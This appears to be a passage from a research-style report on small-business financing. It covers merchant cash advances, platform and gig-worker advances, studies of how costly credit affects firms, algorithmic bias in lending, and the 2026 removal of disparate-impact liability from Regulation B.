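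Square's British page gave an APR of 18.45%, which assumes the borrower takes the full 18 months to repay, but it also said most businesses repay in six to nine months. Square's formula, which compounds, gives an APR of about 40% for repayment in nine months and about 66% for repayment in six.

The deduction adjusts to sales without the owner having to request reconciliation. If the restaurant's sales dropped to $4,000 a day, Square would take $400 instead of $540. But in the American example, the seller must pay at least an eighteenth of the total each month, and Square can debit the seller's bank account for any shortfall. For the restaurant, that minimum would be about $3,100 a month, so its sales would have to fall by more than 70% before it took effect. The British page advertised "£0 in repayments when you don't make sales" but also required a payment of £629 every 60 days.

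Square applies its repayment percentage to gross card sales, including tips and taxes. If a restaurant customer pays $100 for dinner, $8 in tax and a $20 tip, Square takes $12.80 at a 10% rate, although $28 of that payment belongs to the state and the staff.

### Why sales fall after an advance

When repayments rise and fall with sales on a platform, an owner can slow them by moving sales off it. Russel, Shi and Clarke (2025), in *Fintech and financial frictions*, looked for this in the records of a large South African payment processor. Eight months after taking an advance, firms had 16% less revenue passing through the processor than similar firms that had not taken one.

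An earlier, longer version of the study, *Revenue-Based Financing* (2023), put the gap at 15.4%. The researchers matched each firm taking a first advance with an eligible firm in the same industry and month that had similar sales and time on the platform. Firms could get an offer after three months with the processor. The average contract had a factor rate of 1.3 and took 20% of each transaction, which implies repayment in seven or eight months and an APR of 81% if sales hold steady. Firms paid nothing extra for repaying slowly and owed nothing if they closed.

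They then split the gap into three parts:

gap = riskier borrowers + hidden revenue − effect of the financing

Owners who expect a bad year may be keener to borrow, so their sales would have been lower even without the loan. Some borrowers send customers to another processor or ask for cash, which lowers the sales the platform processes. A loan that helps a firm grow has the opposite effect and raises its sales.

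In March 2021 a rival processor based around Durban received $15 million from a member of the World Bank Group and cut the price of its main product by more than half. Firms with advances near Durban then put 10–15% fewer transactions through the original processor than firms with advances around Cape Town, where the rival had little presence. This comparison covers only firms that took advances, so some of the gap may be ordinary switching to a cheaper service. Large payments, which pay down the debt fastest, also fell the most after an advance.

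The other accident was a system error that made firms joining after March 20, 2022 wait six months for a first offer instead of three. Fewer of these firms borrowed, but those that did had about 8% more revenue in the following quarter than earlier borrowers with similar past sales. The longer wait apparently kept out some weaker firms.

The error also created two groups of firms that differed only in whether they had received an offer by month six. Comparing the whole groups, borrowers and non-borrowers together, removes the effect of who chooses to borrow. The remaining difference, about 2,600 rand per borrower over three months, is hidden revenue minus any benefit from the money. The full gap over the same period was about 6,400 rand, so the other 3,800 rand, or roughly 60%, reflects riskier firms choosing to borrow. If borrowers hid 10% of their revenue, as the Durban result suggests,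 they hid about 10,300 rand, and the financing raised sales by about 7,700 rand, or 8%. The margins of error are wide, and Russel and colleagues treat these figures as a guide to the direction of the effects, not their exact size.

In their data, firms on a first advance had repaid an average of 1.06 times the cash after a year, against the 1.3 times they owed. Repeat borrowers had repaid 1.22 times. So a factor rate of 1.30 had left this funder a thin margin on new customers, though some were still paying. The restaurant's funder should earn more at the same rate because it takes fixed debits and holds a personal guarantee.

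Yifei Wu (2025), in *Innovation Meets Incentives*, found the same problem in China. MicroConnect, a company founded in Hong Kong, invests in consumer brands and chains in return for a share of their revenue. The revenue it could see fell significantly soon after it invested, and it struggled to earn back its money. Wu attributes this to hidden revenue and to brands strategically moving their resources. Hiding revenue may be easier for these brands than for a merchant who depends on one processor, because they don't lose a marketplace by steering sales away from MicroConnect, though the two studies cover very different firms.

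### The marketplace as security

*Borrowing from a Bigtech Platform* (Li and Pegoraro, 2023) builds a theory on that dependence. Its merchant has no collateral, knows more than any lender about its future sales, and will default whenever the balance due is larger than the value of staying in business. A bank has to wait until the loan falls due, but a platform can collect what the model calls repayment fees on each sale before then, up to the point where the merchant would rather sell elsewhere.

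Suppose a merchant can sell $100 of goods on a platform but only $80 elsewhere. It owes $60, and staying in business is worth $50 to it. If it owes the money to a bank, it will default, because defaulting leaves it $10 better off. If it owes the money to the platform, the platform can take up to the $20 difference from its sales as they happen. The merchant then owes $40 and is better off paying. The platform can therefore lend to firms that a bank would rationally refuse, even if it knows no more about them than the bank does.

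When a platform starts lending, the strongest merchants keep borrowing from banks and see no change. Merchants that banks refuse gain, provided that they earn enough on the platform for it to risk lending to them. Those in between lose, because banks raise rates and refuse more applicants, including good ones. Banks do this because they are left with a worse mix of customers. Merchants that expect to fail prefer a bank, which, unlike the platform, takes nothing before a default. Whether society as a whole gains from platform lending to the middle group depends largely on how much more the platform pays for its own funds than banks do.

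The middle group's loss depends on the assumption that banks compete fiercely before the platform arrives, so a new lender cannot push prices down. This fits some markets, but not the one Levitin describes, where an owner who is refused credit can turn to an MCA at 115%. A seller who leaves an MCA funder like that for a platform charging 1.13 is probably better off, but the model does not cover that case.

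In Li and Pegoraro's model, the platform can also pay for better information about each merchant. It sometimes charges strong merchants more, to extract more of their profit, and weak ones less, so that they do not default. This differs from charging desperate merchants the most, but the price still depends on what the platform has learned from watching the seller.

### Cheaper credit and more dependence

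The best evidence that these loans help sellers comes from Chinese e-commerce. A 2024 study by Hau and colleagues, summarized by Alpha Architect, compared firms above and below the cutoff for automated credit. Access to credit raised sales and transactions, especially in regions that banks served poorly. The American evidence is mostly anecdotes from interested parties. Amazon, for example, features Ana Guzman, whose children's book company waited five months for a large bank to reject it and then got a Parafin advance with little paperwork.

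This credit narrows borrowers' choice of where to do business. Russel and colleagues calculate that moving all its sales to other channels would cost the average borrower more than 40,000 rand, slightly over a month's revenue. The figure depends on their assumption about hiding sales. They offer it as a sign of how much firms value the processor, but it is also a measure of how much the processor could hurt them.

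A platform may need only its own terms of service to freeze a seller's money, while an MCA funder needs a writ or a court judgment. PayPal warns on its British help page that after a default the whole balance can fall due and it can place limits on the seller's account. For a firm that takes most of its payments through PayPal, that could stop trade as well as credit. Platforms can also withdraw credit. Amazon cut its lending sharply early in the pandemic, when many sellers must have needed cash, later resumed it, and then quit.

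Merchants could bargain better if they could take their sales history to a rival lender, but they could also hide revenue more easily, and lenders would charge more to cover that risk. Brunnermeier and Payne, in *Big techs, credit, and digital money*, argue that no payment system can enforce credit efficiently, limit what the lender extracts and protect users' privacy all at once. Today's platforms give up most of the privacy and most of the limits on what they extract. The main warning sign is that so few of them publish their prices. The published prices are nonetheless well below those of typical merchant cash advances, and the evidence of predatory terms is much weaker for platforms than for funders that cold-call businesses.

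### Advances for gig workers

Delivery and ride-hailing companies classify their workers as independent contractors, so each driver is legally a small business. This lets funders advertise business advances to people who would otherwise look for a payday loan. A Facebook ad for the funder Fundo featured an Uber driver who had been turned down by three banks and got $3,200 the same day after Fundo looked at the driver's bank deposits.

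*With Gig Worker Cash Advance Our Broken Labor Market Brings Desperation Finance to Work* (Hicks, 2026), written for the advocacy group Protect Borrowers, describes the terms. KoinsYa, one of the funders, advertised a $380 advance with a factor rate of 1.4, a $38 origination fee and daily payments of $38, for a total cost of $190. Hicks used an online calculator and got an APR of 2,381%. That figure is right if KoinsYa withholds the fee, so that the worker receives $342 and repays $532 in 14 debits, and if the daily rate is annualized over 365 days. Annualized over 252 business days, it is about 1,640%. Either way, the worker pays more than half the cash received in charges over two or three weeks.

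These funders do not control the app that pays the driver, so they collect more aggressively. Borrowers have complained that Giggle Finance tries to debit their accounts as soon as banks open, sometimes up to ten times a day, which can cause overdrafts. Hicks also found thousands of filings by Fundo and Giggle in Colorado, Ohio and Pennsylvania, claiming workers' bank accounts, Cash App accounts and the accounts into which platforms pay them. A funder with a valid claim can tell whoever owes the worker money to pay the funder instead, though the filing alone does not freeze an account. Some workers said they had to pay hundreds of dollars to have the claim removed.

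## What high-cost credit does to firms

No independent study appears to have measured how merchant cash advances (MCAs) sold through brokers affect the firms that take them. Researchers have surveyed borrowers, searched bankruptcy files and measured the effects of other credit, some much cheaper than the restaurant's advance and some more expensive. Surveys and bankruptcy files show what happened to borrowers, but to find out whether the credit caused it, researchers also have to estimate how the same firms would have done without the money, usually by following similar firms that didn't get it.

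### What borrowers report

In 2025 the Federal Reserve Banks began asking borrowers in their annual survey whether the full cost of their financing, including fees and penalties, matched what they had expected when they accepted it. Online lenders' customers were the most likely to have paid more than expected, and were also the least satisfied.

| Lender | Cost higher than expected | Satisfied | Neutral | Dissatisfied |
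|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online lender | 60% | 35% | 51% | 15% |
| Finance company | 44% | 57% | 31% | 12% |
| Small bank | 37% | 65% | 28% | 6% |
| Large bank | 32% | 64% | 28% | 8% |

(The cost column covers firms that took the money. The satisfaction columns also include firms that turned down an offer.)

Among firms that applied to an online lender, 61% complained of a high interest rate and 38% of unfavorable repayment terms. Among bank applicants, about 30% complained of the rate and 10% to 13% of the terms. *Findings from Research on Small Business Borrower Experiences* (Wiersch, 2026) reports that in 2021, approved online applicants had more trouble with rates and terms than rejected ones did, a pattern not found among bank applicants. This suggests that the online complaints did not come mainly from applicants annoyed at a rejection.

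Sixty percent of borrowers paid more than they expected, but only about one in six online applicants said the lender had failed to describe costs or terms clearly at the start. Owners can misread a price without noticing. In Federal Reserve focus groups that Wiersch describes, owners said sample credit products were easy to compare, then often got the costs wrong. On real lenders' websites, Fed researchers found a product with "9% simple interest" that had an APR of about 46% over six months.

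Online lenders also tend to serve riskier firms, which struggle to get approval anywhere, as Wiersch explained in the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's *Amplifying Voices with the Small Business Credit Survey* (2026). In the survey's raw counts, among applicants with a known credit score, 64% of those at online lenders had a middling or poor one, compared with 28% at large banks.

The lenders and their products probably account for part of the gap in surprise, because credit scores alone seem unlikely to produce it. By a rough calculation, if only the score mattered, not the type of lender, about 88% of riskier borrowers and 11% of safer ones would have to find their costs higher than expected to produce the 60% and 32% in the table. But credit scores miss other differences between borrowers that may also contribute to the gap. An owner who urgently needs cash may read any contract carelessly,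 and a firm in trouble is more likely to run up late fees.

The survey is also limited as evidence on MCAs because its "online lender" category mixes MCA funders with companies such as PayPal that mostly charge less. It covers only firms that are still open, so it misses owners whose businesses closed while they were repaying an advance, and those owners would probably have reported worse experiences.

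### Bankruptcy records

Bankruptcy files cover failed firms and list their debts in more detail than any survey. In *Where Do Small Firms Get Debt Financing?*, Chernenko and Wang collected creditors' claims against 637 small firms that went bankrupt in Florida between 2019 and 2021. Merchant cash advance (MCA) funders had claims against 10.4% of the firms, and MCAs made up an average of 47% of the borrowing at the firms with such claims. The true share of firms with MCAs may be higher, because the researchers left out claims worth less than 2.5% of the total and some funders file no claim.

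These figures can't show how often MCA customers fail without a count of all Florida firms that had advances, including those that repaid them. Suppose 1% of small firms go bankrupt in a year. If 7% of all firms use MCAs, as in the latest Reserve Banks survey, the Florida figure implies that about 1.5% of users go bankrupt, or about 3.5% if only 3% of firms use them. Even an exact rate would not show that the advances caused the failures, since firms already in trouble are more likely to take them.

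Individual cases show how an advance can speed up a firm's failure. Bloomberg Government's *Merchant Cash Advances Surface in Health-Care Bankruptcies* (2026) reported that MCAs were rare in health-care bankruptcies until recently. Prestige Healthcare Resources, a Maryland provider, said it filed for bankruptcy after a funder told the Medicaid office in Washington, D.C., to send Prestige's payments to the funder. That diverted about $500,000 that Prestige needed to operate. A fertility clinic near Orlando said its MCA payments had "suffocated" its operating income, reducing it by about $20,000 a week. Kara Bruce, the law professor, told Bloomberg that some companies enter bankruptcy with six, seven or eight advances.

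These are debtors' own accounts, and debtors have a reason to blame a creditor they are fighting in court. Clinics also had other problems, since insurers and government programs pay them slowly and deny many claims. Prestige was already short of cash when it turned to advances. Ryan Rosett, co-founder of the MCA provider Credibly, says payments "flex with collections", so a slow month need not become a crisis. Any clinics for which that worked would have had no reason to go to court, and Bloomberg notes that MCAs seldom become visible until someone sues or goes bankrupt.

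### Studies of online credit

The most detailed evidence on online loans to small firms comes from France, where only banks could lend to firms until a 2014 change in the law let online platforms do so. *Collateral Effects* (Beaumont, Tang and Vansteenberghe, 2024) follows firms that borrowed from ten platforms between 2014 and 2019, and compares them with similar firms that had borrowed from a new bank and with applicants that a platform had rejected. The platform borrowers numbered about 2,000, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Fintech Lending Helps SMEs Access Bank Funding*.

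Within six months of the online loan, the borrowers' bank credit had risen by about 20%. The online loans were unsecured, so a firm could buy a machine with the money and then pledge the machine to a bank for a further loan. Bank credit did not rise significantly when firms used the online loan for other purposes. The result held in a test meant to rule out the possibility that eager borrowers were just applying to platforms and banks at the same time. The test used differences in how much collateral firms' existing banks demanded, which pushed some firms toward the platforms for reasons unrelated to their need for credit.

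Safer firms, those paying below the median interest rate, defaulted no more often than similar bank customers. Riskier firms defaulted more often, and Beaumont and colleagues suggest this may be because costlier loans carry heavier repayments.

The benefit in the French result probably does not carry over to MCAs. An MCA funder typically takes a lien on most of what the firm owns, so a restaurant that bought an oven with its advance would have trouble pledging it to a bank. The French loans were also far cheaper than the restaurant's advance at 115% APR. They ran for about three years and earned investors an average of 4.9% a year after platform fees. The extra defaults among riskier borrowers are therefore the more relevant finding, and they occurred even at that lower price.

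*The Real Effects of Fintech Lending on SMEs*, by Afonso, Ferreira and colleagues, also found gains among firms that took online loans. Firms that borrowed through a platform where investors lend directly to businesses increased investment, jobs and sales more than rejected applicants did. But these borrowers were creditworthy and could already borrow from banks, whereas MCA funders serve many firms that can't.

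Chinese studies cover smaller and less established sellers. Hau, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *FinTech Credit and Entrepreneurial Growth*, found that automatic credit lines on Alibaba's marketplace raised vendors' sales and customer ratings, with larger gains for vendors with little collateral and those whose risk was harder to judge. Chen, Bu and Zhou (2023), in *Fintech Development and Small Business Resilience*, used a Chinese innovation policy to study the growth of online credit. They found that it helped small firms after natural disasters, partly by letting them replace short-term bank loans with longer online ones, whereas a merchant cash advance usually shortens the term of a firm's debts.

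An experiment in Bosnia randomly gave microloans to applicants whom ordinary lenders considered too unreliable. According to *Exact parametric causal mediation analysis for a binary outcome* (2018), the loans had positive effects on many of the social and economic outcomes measured. Random selection makes this strong evidence about those applicants, but a Bosnian household with a microloan is in a very different position from an American restaurant repaying through daily debits.

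### The closest tests of cash advances

Russel and colleagues estimated that advances in South Africa raised sales by roughly 8% over three months, which is too short a period to show whether the firms survived. Unlike the restaurant, those firms repaid a true share of their sales and owed nothing more if they closed.

The payment company Stripe, which offers its customers both loans and MCAs, ran its own trial from 2023 to 2025. *Businesses grow revenue on Stripe 27 percentage points faster after accepting financing*, by Stripe employees Wen and Jaeel, compares businesses that took the money with similar ones that had no access to it. Stripe calls this a randomized trial, but even if it chose at random who could get an offer, the owners who accepted were not a random group. They may have had the best plans or been the shortest of cash. A cleaner test would compare everyone who got an offer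 with everyone who didn't, but Stripe's article does not include that result.

The average gain of 27 points was also uneven. The tenth of businesses that gained most grew 211 points faster. If all businesses count equally, that tenth contributes about 21 of the 27 points, and the other nine-tenths gained six to seven points on average. Some may have grown more slowly. Wen and Jaeel measured only revenue that passed through Stripe, so they could not tell whether a business made a profit, moved sales elsewhere or closed owing money to other funders.

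### A cheap loan and an expensive one

Two American studies have a stronger design because the lenders used a credit score cutoff to decide who got a loan. Owners just above and just below a cutoff are much alike on average, so if their outcomes later differ, the loan is the likely reason.

*After the Storm* (Collier, Howell and Rendell, 2024) studies the SBA's loans to firms damaged by hurricanes, floods and other disasters. It uses 22 cutoffs that the agency applied between 2005 and 2017. Owners just above a cutoff were about 12 percentage points more likely to get a loan than those just below. Dividing the difference in firms' outcomes by that difference in approvals gives the effect of the loan itself.

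The loans lowered a firm's chance of closing by 13 percentage points, compared with an average closure rate of 21% among rejected firms. They lowered the chance of bankruptcy by 3.8 percentage points, or 86%. The effects lasted for years, so the loans did more than delay closures. Private lenders also lent the firms about $18,000 more. A September 2026 working paper from the Census Bureau found that the program preserved nearly a tenth of the jobs that disaster-hit counties would otherwise have lost.

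But the typical disaster loan charged 4% interest and ran for 17 years. On those terms, the restaurant would repay its $50,000 at about $338 a month, less than its funder takes in a day. The loans also went to firms with a specific problem to fix, such as a flooded shop. The study shows how much a lack of cash can damage such firms, but not whether cash at 115% would help them.

The second study, *Do Payday Loans Cause Bankruptcy?* (Skiba and Tobacman, 2019), looked at payday loans, small advances that households repay on their next payday. It used records of 145,159 people who first applied to a Texas lender between 2000 and 2004. The lender approved 97% of first-time applicants above its cutoff and almost none below it. Loans averaged about $300 and carried an 18% charge for two weeks, an APR of 468%. In the main estimate, access to the loans nearly doubled the yearly rate of personal bankruptcy.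 Other estimates of the increase ranged from 21% to 185%.

Skiba and Tobacman think a loan as small as $300 could lead to bankruptcy because the repeated charges worsened the household's cash flow. Someone who kept $300 outstanding for a year would pay about $1,400 in charges and still owe the $300.

The restaurant's advance looks more like a payday loan than a disaster loan because it is expensive and the owner has to repay it almost at once out of current income. Still, the payday study is about households, and other research on payday loans has found mixed results. A firm might earn money from what it borrows, unlike a household that borrows to cover rent. Bankruptcy can also help people by clearing old debts, so a higher bankruptcy rate is not a pure measure of harm.

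### Firms with nowhere else to go

Funders' best argument is that many of their customers could not get money from anyone else. The disaster-loan results support part of this argument, since firms that could not borrow closed far more often. *Business Microloans for U.S. Subprime Borrowers* supports the same part. It studied startup loan applications to Accion Texas, a nonprofit lender, and found that access to credit matters for the success of owners with weak credit.

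Online lenders reach places that banks neglect. FedFin's *BIS Research Finds in Favor of Fintech Small-Business Finance* summarizes a study finding that two American online platforms lent more in areas with high unemployment and many business bankruptcies. Chernenko and Wang found that Florida firms in counties where a few banks held most of the deposits had less bank debt and more receivables financing, which includes merchant cash advances.

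Whether an advance rescues a firm depends largely on why the firm needs it. Suppose the restaurant's kitchen floods and it must find $30,000 this week or close permanently. Its costs take 92% of sales, as before, so it normally clears $432 a day. It takes the $50,000 advance, pays for the repairs, and uses part of the remaining $20,000 to help meet the debits. After 120 business days it has about $6,800 left, no debt, and earnings of about $109,000 a year again, so the owner was right to take the money even at 115%.

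Suppose instead that there was no flood, but sales have dropped to $4,000 a day while costs stay at $4,200. The restaurant loses $200 a day before the debits and $742 after them, so the $50,000 lasts 67 business days. If sales haven't recovered by then, the restaurant closes owing about $28,700, which the funder can pursue through the owner's personal guarantee. Without the advance, the owner would have lost the restaurant three months earlier but kept their savings. A $50,000 loan with no payments for the first year would have kept the restaurant open for 250 business days.

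Many firms borrow for reasons closer to the second case. In the Reserve Banks' survey, 56% of firms that applied for any kind of financing wanted it for operating expenses and 46% to expand or pursue an opportunity, with some giving both reasons. Operating expenses include wages paid before a busy season, so not all of the 56% were failing.

Weak firms may also gain less even from generous credit. *Structure, Risk, and Access to Credit* (Qu, 2025) found that the government's pandemic loans modestly improved firms' failure-risk and delinquency-risk rankings, but helped very small and highly stressed firms less. Most of those loans were forgivable, unlike an MCA. A 2025 paper in the Census Bureau's series found that when companies borrowed heavily to pay their private-equity owners, the new debt sharply raised their rates of closure and bankruptcy. Those companies are much larger than a restaurant,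 but they too took on debt without putting the money into the business.

AI could help refused firms by making ordinary bank credit easier to get. Another 2025 paper in the series found that American banks using more AI lent more to distant small firms, charged them lower rates and had fewer defaults among them. It used banks' distance from AI vendors to argue that the technology was the cause. The data covered only banks, from 2017 to 2019, before today's models. An MCA funder with the same tools would also find better customers, but it has less reason to pass on the savings because its customers rarely compare prices.

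### The data that would settle it

Funders already hold most of the data needed to study how MCAs affect firms. If a funder rejects applicants below a certain score, researchers could compare firms on either side of the cutoff, as in the disaster and payday studies. Collier and colleagues then matched firms to Census and credit-bureau records to see which ones closed, went bankrupt or cut staff. A study of MCAs would also need records of the owners' personal bankruptcies, because of the guarantees, and data from many funders, because a firm rejected by one may get an advance from another. Public lien filings could not replace those funders' records, since Chernenko and Wang found filings for only about half of the loans in their data.

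A lottery would be better still, with a funder choosing at random which borderline applicants to approve. To detect a rise in closures from 20% to 25%, the study would need about 1,100 firms in each group. The funder could also assign repayment terms at random, so that some firms repaid in 120 debits and others repaid the same total in 240. If the firms with 240 debits survived more often, faster repayment would be causing closures, and a regulator could address that without capping prices.

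To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would need to know when each funder replaced human underwriters with models. They could then check whether closures, repeat advances and prices changed differently after the switch for that funder's customers than for customers of funders that had not yet switched.

Federal data on small-business lending won't show how merchant cash advances (MCAs) affect firms, because the rule for collecting it excludes them. But two American online lenders opened their loan files for the study of bank data by Howell, Matsumoto and Cochran, and a South African payment processor did the same for Russel and colleagues. Texas may offer a test that doesn't require a funder's permission, because it has restricted automatic debits. Researchers could compare business closures there and in neighboring states before and after the change, but the effect would be hard to detect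 because MCA users are a small share of all firms.

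## Discrimination and the right to reasons

Lending software can treat a group of business owners unfairly by refusing firms that would have repaid, or by approving them only for expensive credit when they qualify for something cheaper, which fair-lending lawyers call steering. Steering is harder for an owner to notice than a refusal, because someone whom a broker's matching tool sends to a merchant cash advance (MCA) may never learn that a bank would have lent to them. Software can also remove unfairness when the people it replaces are prejudiced.

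### Who got the pandemic loans

The best evidence on automation and race in small-business lending comes from the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP), which provided more than $800 billion in government-backed loans during the pandemic. Private lenders received far more applications than they could handle, so they decided whom to serve first. In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) studied which lenders served Black-owned firms. They predicted the owner's race from names and locations for 4.2 million loans, and got similar results for borrowers who had stated their race.

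Online lenders, which had the most automated systems, made 17.4% of all loans but 53.6% of the loans to Black-owned firms. These firms received 26.5% of online lenders' loans, compared with 6.2% at the four largest banks and 3.3% at small banks. Much of the gap came from size and location. Automated lenders can afford to make smaller loans and don't need a branch nearby, which suits many Black-owned firms. Black-owned firms were 40 percentage points more likely than others to borrow from an online lender before the researchers accounted for such differences, and 12.1 points more likely afterward.

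Some smaller banks hired a software company partway through the program to process their applications. Before the change, Black-owned firms received 4.4% of these banks' loans. Afterward, that share rose by 6 percentage points compared with similar banks that did not automate, or by 4.3 points after adjusting for the size, location and type of firm.

Further evidence comes from Lendio, a loan marketplace that sent about 280,000 completed applications to banks and online lenders nearly at random, without letting owners choose the lender. Online lenders were as likely to fund Black-owned firms as any others. Conventional lenders were 3.9 percentage points less likely to fund them, and Black-owned firms were 5.8 points more likely to get no PPP loan at all when their application went to a conventional lender. Black-owned firms also relied more on online lenders in places with more anti-Black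 prejudice, which the researchers measured with internet searches, bias tests, housing segregation and other indicators. Howell and colleagues conclude that automation helped partly because it left less to the judgment of prejudiced staff.

The government guaranteed every loan in the program in full and set the amount as a fixed share of payroll, with no variation in the other terms. Lenders therefore had no reason to avoid risky firms, so risk cannot explain the racial gaps. But the evidence is less informative about ordinary credit, because the program's software only had to check documents such as payroll records. It did not have to predict defaults or set prices, as an MCA funder's software may. If Black owners also depend on online lenders for ordinary credit, automation could bring them both more approvals and higher costs.

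### A model that cannot see sex or race

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, an audit that compares the profit on loans to different groups, shows what can go wrong when software sets the price. It covers 79,251 three-year personal loans to consumers, all from 2019, on a platform that approved and priced them without human involvement and did not use race or sex in its decisions.

Loans to women returned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, while loans to other racial groups returned between 8.3% and 8.8%. The platform aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, so the researchers checked whether that, rather than overpricing, could explain the gaps. It could not, because Black and male borrowers had some of the highest target returns, yet their loans earned less.

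The platform would not share its risk scores, so the researchers trained a model on the same inputs. That model overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers. Such errors can happen without anyone intending them. Suppose, hypothetically, that a group of borrowers with the same credit record is half women and half men, and that 8% of the women and 12% of the men default. A model that does not use sex as an input would give everyone a risk of 10%, so the women would pay for some of the men's defaults.

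In the study, adding race and sex to the model corrected the errors. But fair-lending law forbids lenders from doing this, because it treats people differently based on those traits.

The gaps are about a percentage point, far smaller than the price of a merchant cash advance, and the audit does not show which business owners a funder's model would score wrongly. But lenders to small firms rely heavily on the owner's personal credit record, so similar errors could affect business loans. The profit comparison also covers only people who got loans, so it can't show whether refusals were unfair.

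### How a wrong belief can last

A lender that refuses a group never sees whether its members would have repaid. Bouyamourn and Tolbert (2025) model this problem theoretically in *Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending*. In their model, two groups are equally profitable to lend to on average, but a mainstream bank wrongly believes that returns from one are unusually variable. The bank must also limit its chance of a large loss.

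Suppose the bank expects to earn $4 on every $100 it lends to the group and will accept at most a 5% chance of losing more than $10. If returns follow a bell curve, it can lend only if their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary, is below about $8.50. The true figure is $8, but the bank refuses to lend because it believes the figure is $10. A subprime lender that earns $8 by charging more can accept a standard deviation of up to about $10.90 under the same loss limit, so it lends even if it shares the mistake. Because the bank makes no loans to the group, it never learns that its estimate was wrong.

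In the model, a temporary subsidy or partial guarantee solves the problem. The bank makes enough loans to learn the group's true risk, then keeps lending without support, and its competition lowers the subprime lender's prices.

The paper has no data and is not specifically about firms, but its mechanism could apply to them. For example, a bank that refuses young restaurants in one part of town learns nothing about them, while the MCA funders that serve them collect years of repayment records. A bank that refused owners explicitly because of their race would be breaking the law, but it could unintentionally exclude many of the same owners by screening for location or a short credit history. Bouyamourn and Tolbert cite a 2016 mortgage study in which Black and Hispanic borrowers were concentrated at high-risk lenders even when their credit records were good. No comparable study appears to exist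 for MCAs.

### What business lenders must do

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination against firms as well as consumers in every part of a credit transaction. In 1974 it covered only sex and marital status, and in 1976 Congress added race, color, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance and the use of certain consumer-credit rights. Regulation B, which implements the law, lets a lender refuse a weak firm or charge it a high price, but not for a forbidden reason.

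ECOA also entitles applicants to reasons for a refusal, though Regulation B gives firms weaker rights than consumers. A consumer normally gets a written notice within 30 days of completing an application, with either the main reasons or an explanation of how to get them. A firm with revenue of $1 million or less in its last fiscal year has similar rights, but the lender may announce the refusal orally and may explain the right to reasons when the firm applies. The lender need only tell a larger firm its decision within a reasonable time, and must give written reasons only if the firm requests them in writing within 60 days. The restaurant's sales of $5,400 on 252 business days come to about $1.36 million a year, so its owner would have to request reasons in writing.

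The reasons must be specific, so a lender can't simply cite its internal policies or a score that was too low. But the duty covers refusals better than steering. A lender owes no explanation if it offers less money or worse terms than the owner requested and the owner accepts. If a broker sends the restaurant's application to five funders and the owner takes the only offer, the other four don't have to give reasons either. The owner could sign for an advance at 115% without learning why anyone turned down a cheaper request.

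When a platform shows loan offers only to sellers its software has selected, the other sellers never apply, so they probably have no refusal to ask the platform to explain.

### Why a true reason can be hard to give

With an old-fashioned scorecard, a lender can explain a refusal fairly easily. The applicant earns points for each factor, such as years in business, and the lender lists the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average. Regulation B's official commentary accepts this method and advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

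In random forests and similar machine-learning models, the effect of one factor can depend on the others, so factors have no fixed point values to compare. In the invented example below, a lender refuses any firm with a predicted default risk above 25%. The applicant, a restaurant, often has low balances and is already paying another funder by daily debit.

| Restaurant's bank record | Predicted risk of default |
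|---|---|
| Healthy balances, no daily debits | 15% |
| Low balances only | 16% |
| Daily debits only | 16% |
| Low balances and daily debits | 30% |

Low balances add one point of risk to a clean record, but 14 if the restaurant already has daily debits. A common way to divide the risk between factors, the Shapley value, averages a factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be added. Here it gives each factor 7.5 points. The lender could truthfully list both factors, but the owner would not learn that the restaurant would have passed if it had only one of them. Real models use dozens of inputs, many of which measure the same underlying problem. Overdrafts, failed payments and low balances may split the points so evenly that each looks minor, and a less important factor could be listed first.

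The reason a lender gives can also accurately reflect what the model relied on and still be wrong about the business. If software mistakes a restaurant customer's regular Zelle payments for the owner's own money, the lender may refuse the restaurant for insufficient revenue. Regulation B's commentary does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the owner may have no way to spot the mistake.

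Lenders can avoid some of these problems by using simpler models, though a lender with many records might lose some accuracy.

### The end of the effects test

Until 2026, Regulation B recognized two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating an applicant differently because of a protected trait. Disparate impact, which the regulation called the effects test, means harming a protected group through a rule that looks neutral.

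For example, suppose a bank will not make business loans of less than $100,000. The minimum applies to everyone, but it would probably exclude more Black-owned firms, which tended to receive smaller loans in the pandemic program. Under the effects test, a refused owner could have sued by showing that difference. The bank would then have had to justify its policy, and the owner could have answered that the bank had refused to use a less discriminatory alternative (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022, *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*). Here, that alternative might be automated processing that makes small loans affordable.

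The CFPB rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on April 22, removed the effects test and added a statement that ECOA does not recognize it. The change took effect on July 21, 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

The CFPB based its decision mainly on the wording of ECOA, which bars discrimination "on the basis of" protected traits. In 2015 the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, relying partly on language in that law about the consequences of actions. The CFPB found no such language in ECOA. It also worried that lenders might consider race when designing policies, to avoid unequal results, and that fear of lawsuits might discourage cheaper or more innovative methods. An April 2025 executive order had directed agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible.

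Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the rule opposed it. Opponents cited the 1976 Senate report on ECOA, which said that courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices". They also argued that the effects test matters more as lenders adopt artificial intelligence, since a model can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. Supporters answered that ECOA still forbids lenders to use a neutral factor as a deliberate stand-in for race. To benefit from that protection, an owner must prove that the lender acted on purpose.

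The practical loss is hard to judge because the effects test was already difficult to use. Kumar and colleagues found no successful challenge to credit scores under the test as of 2022, and lenders outside the mortgage market rarely hold data on applicants' race. But the threat of a lawsuit gave lenders a reason to check their models.

The test could also have limited some pricing based on how urgently a firm needs money. According to *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, courts have accepted only creditworthiness to justify unequal lending results, and in 2008 a federal court in Massachusetts rejected "market forces" as a defense of different loan terms for Black and white borrowers. A funder that charged desperate firms more could have been vulnerable to a discrimination claim if those firms were disproportionately Black-owned. Under the revised regulation, the owners would have to show that the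 funder intended to discriminate.

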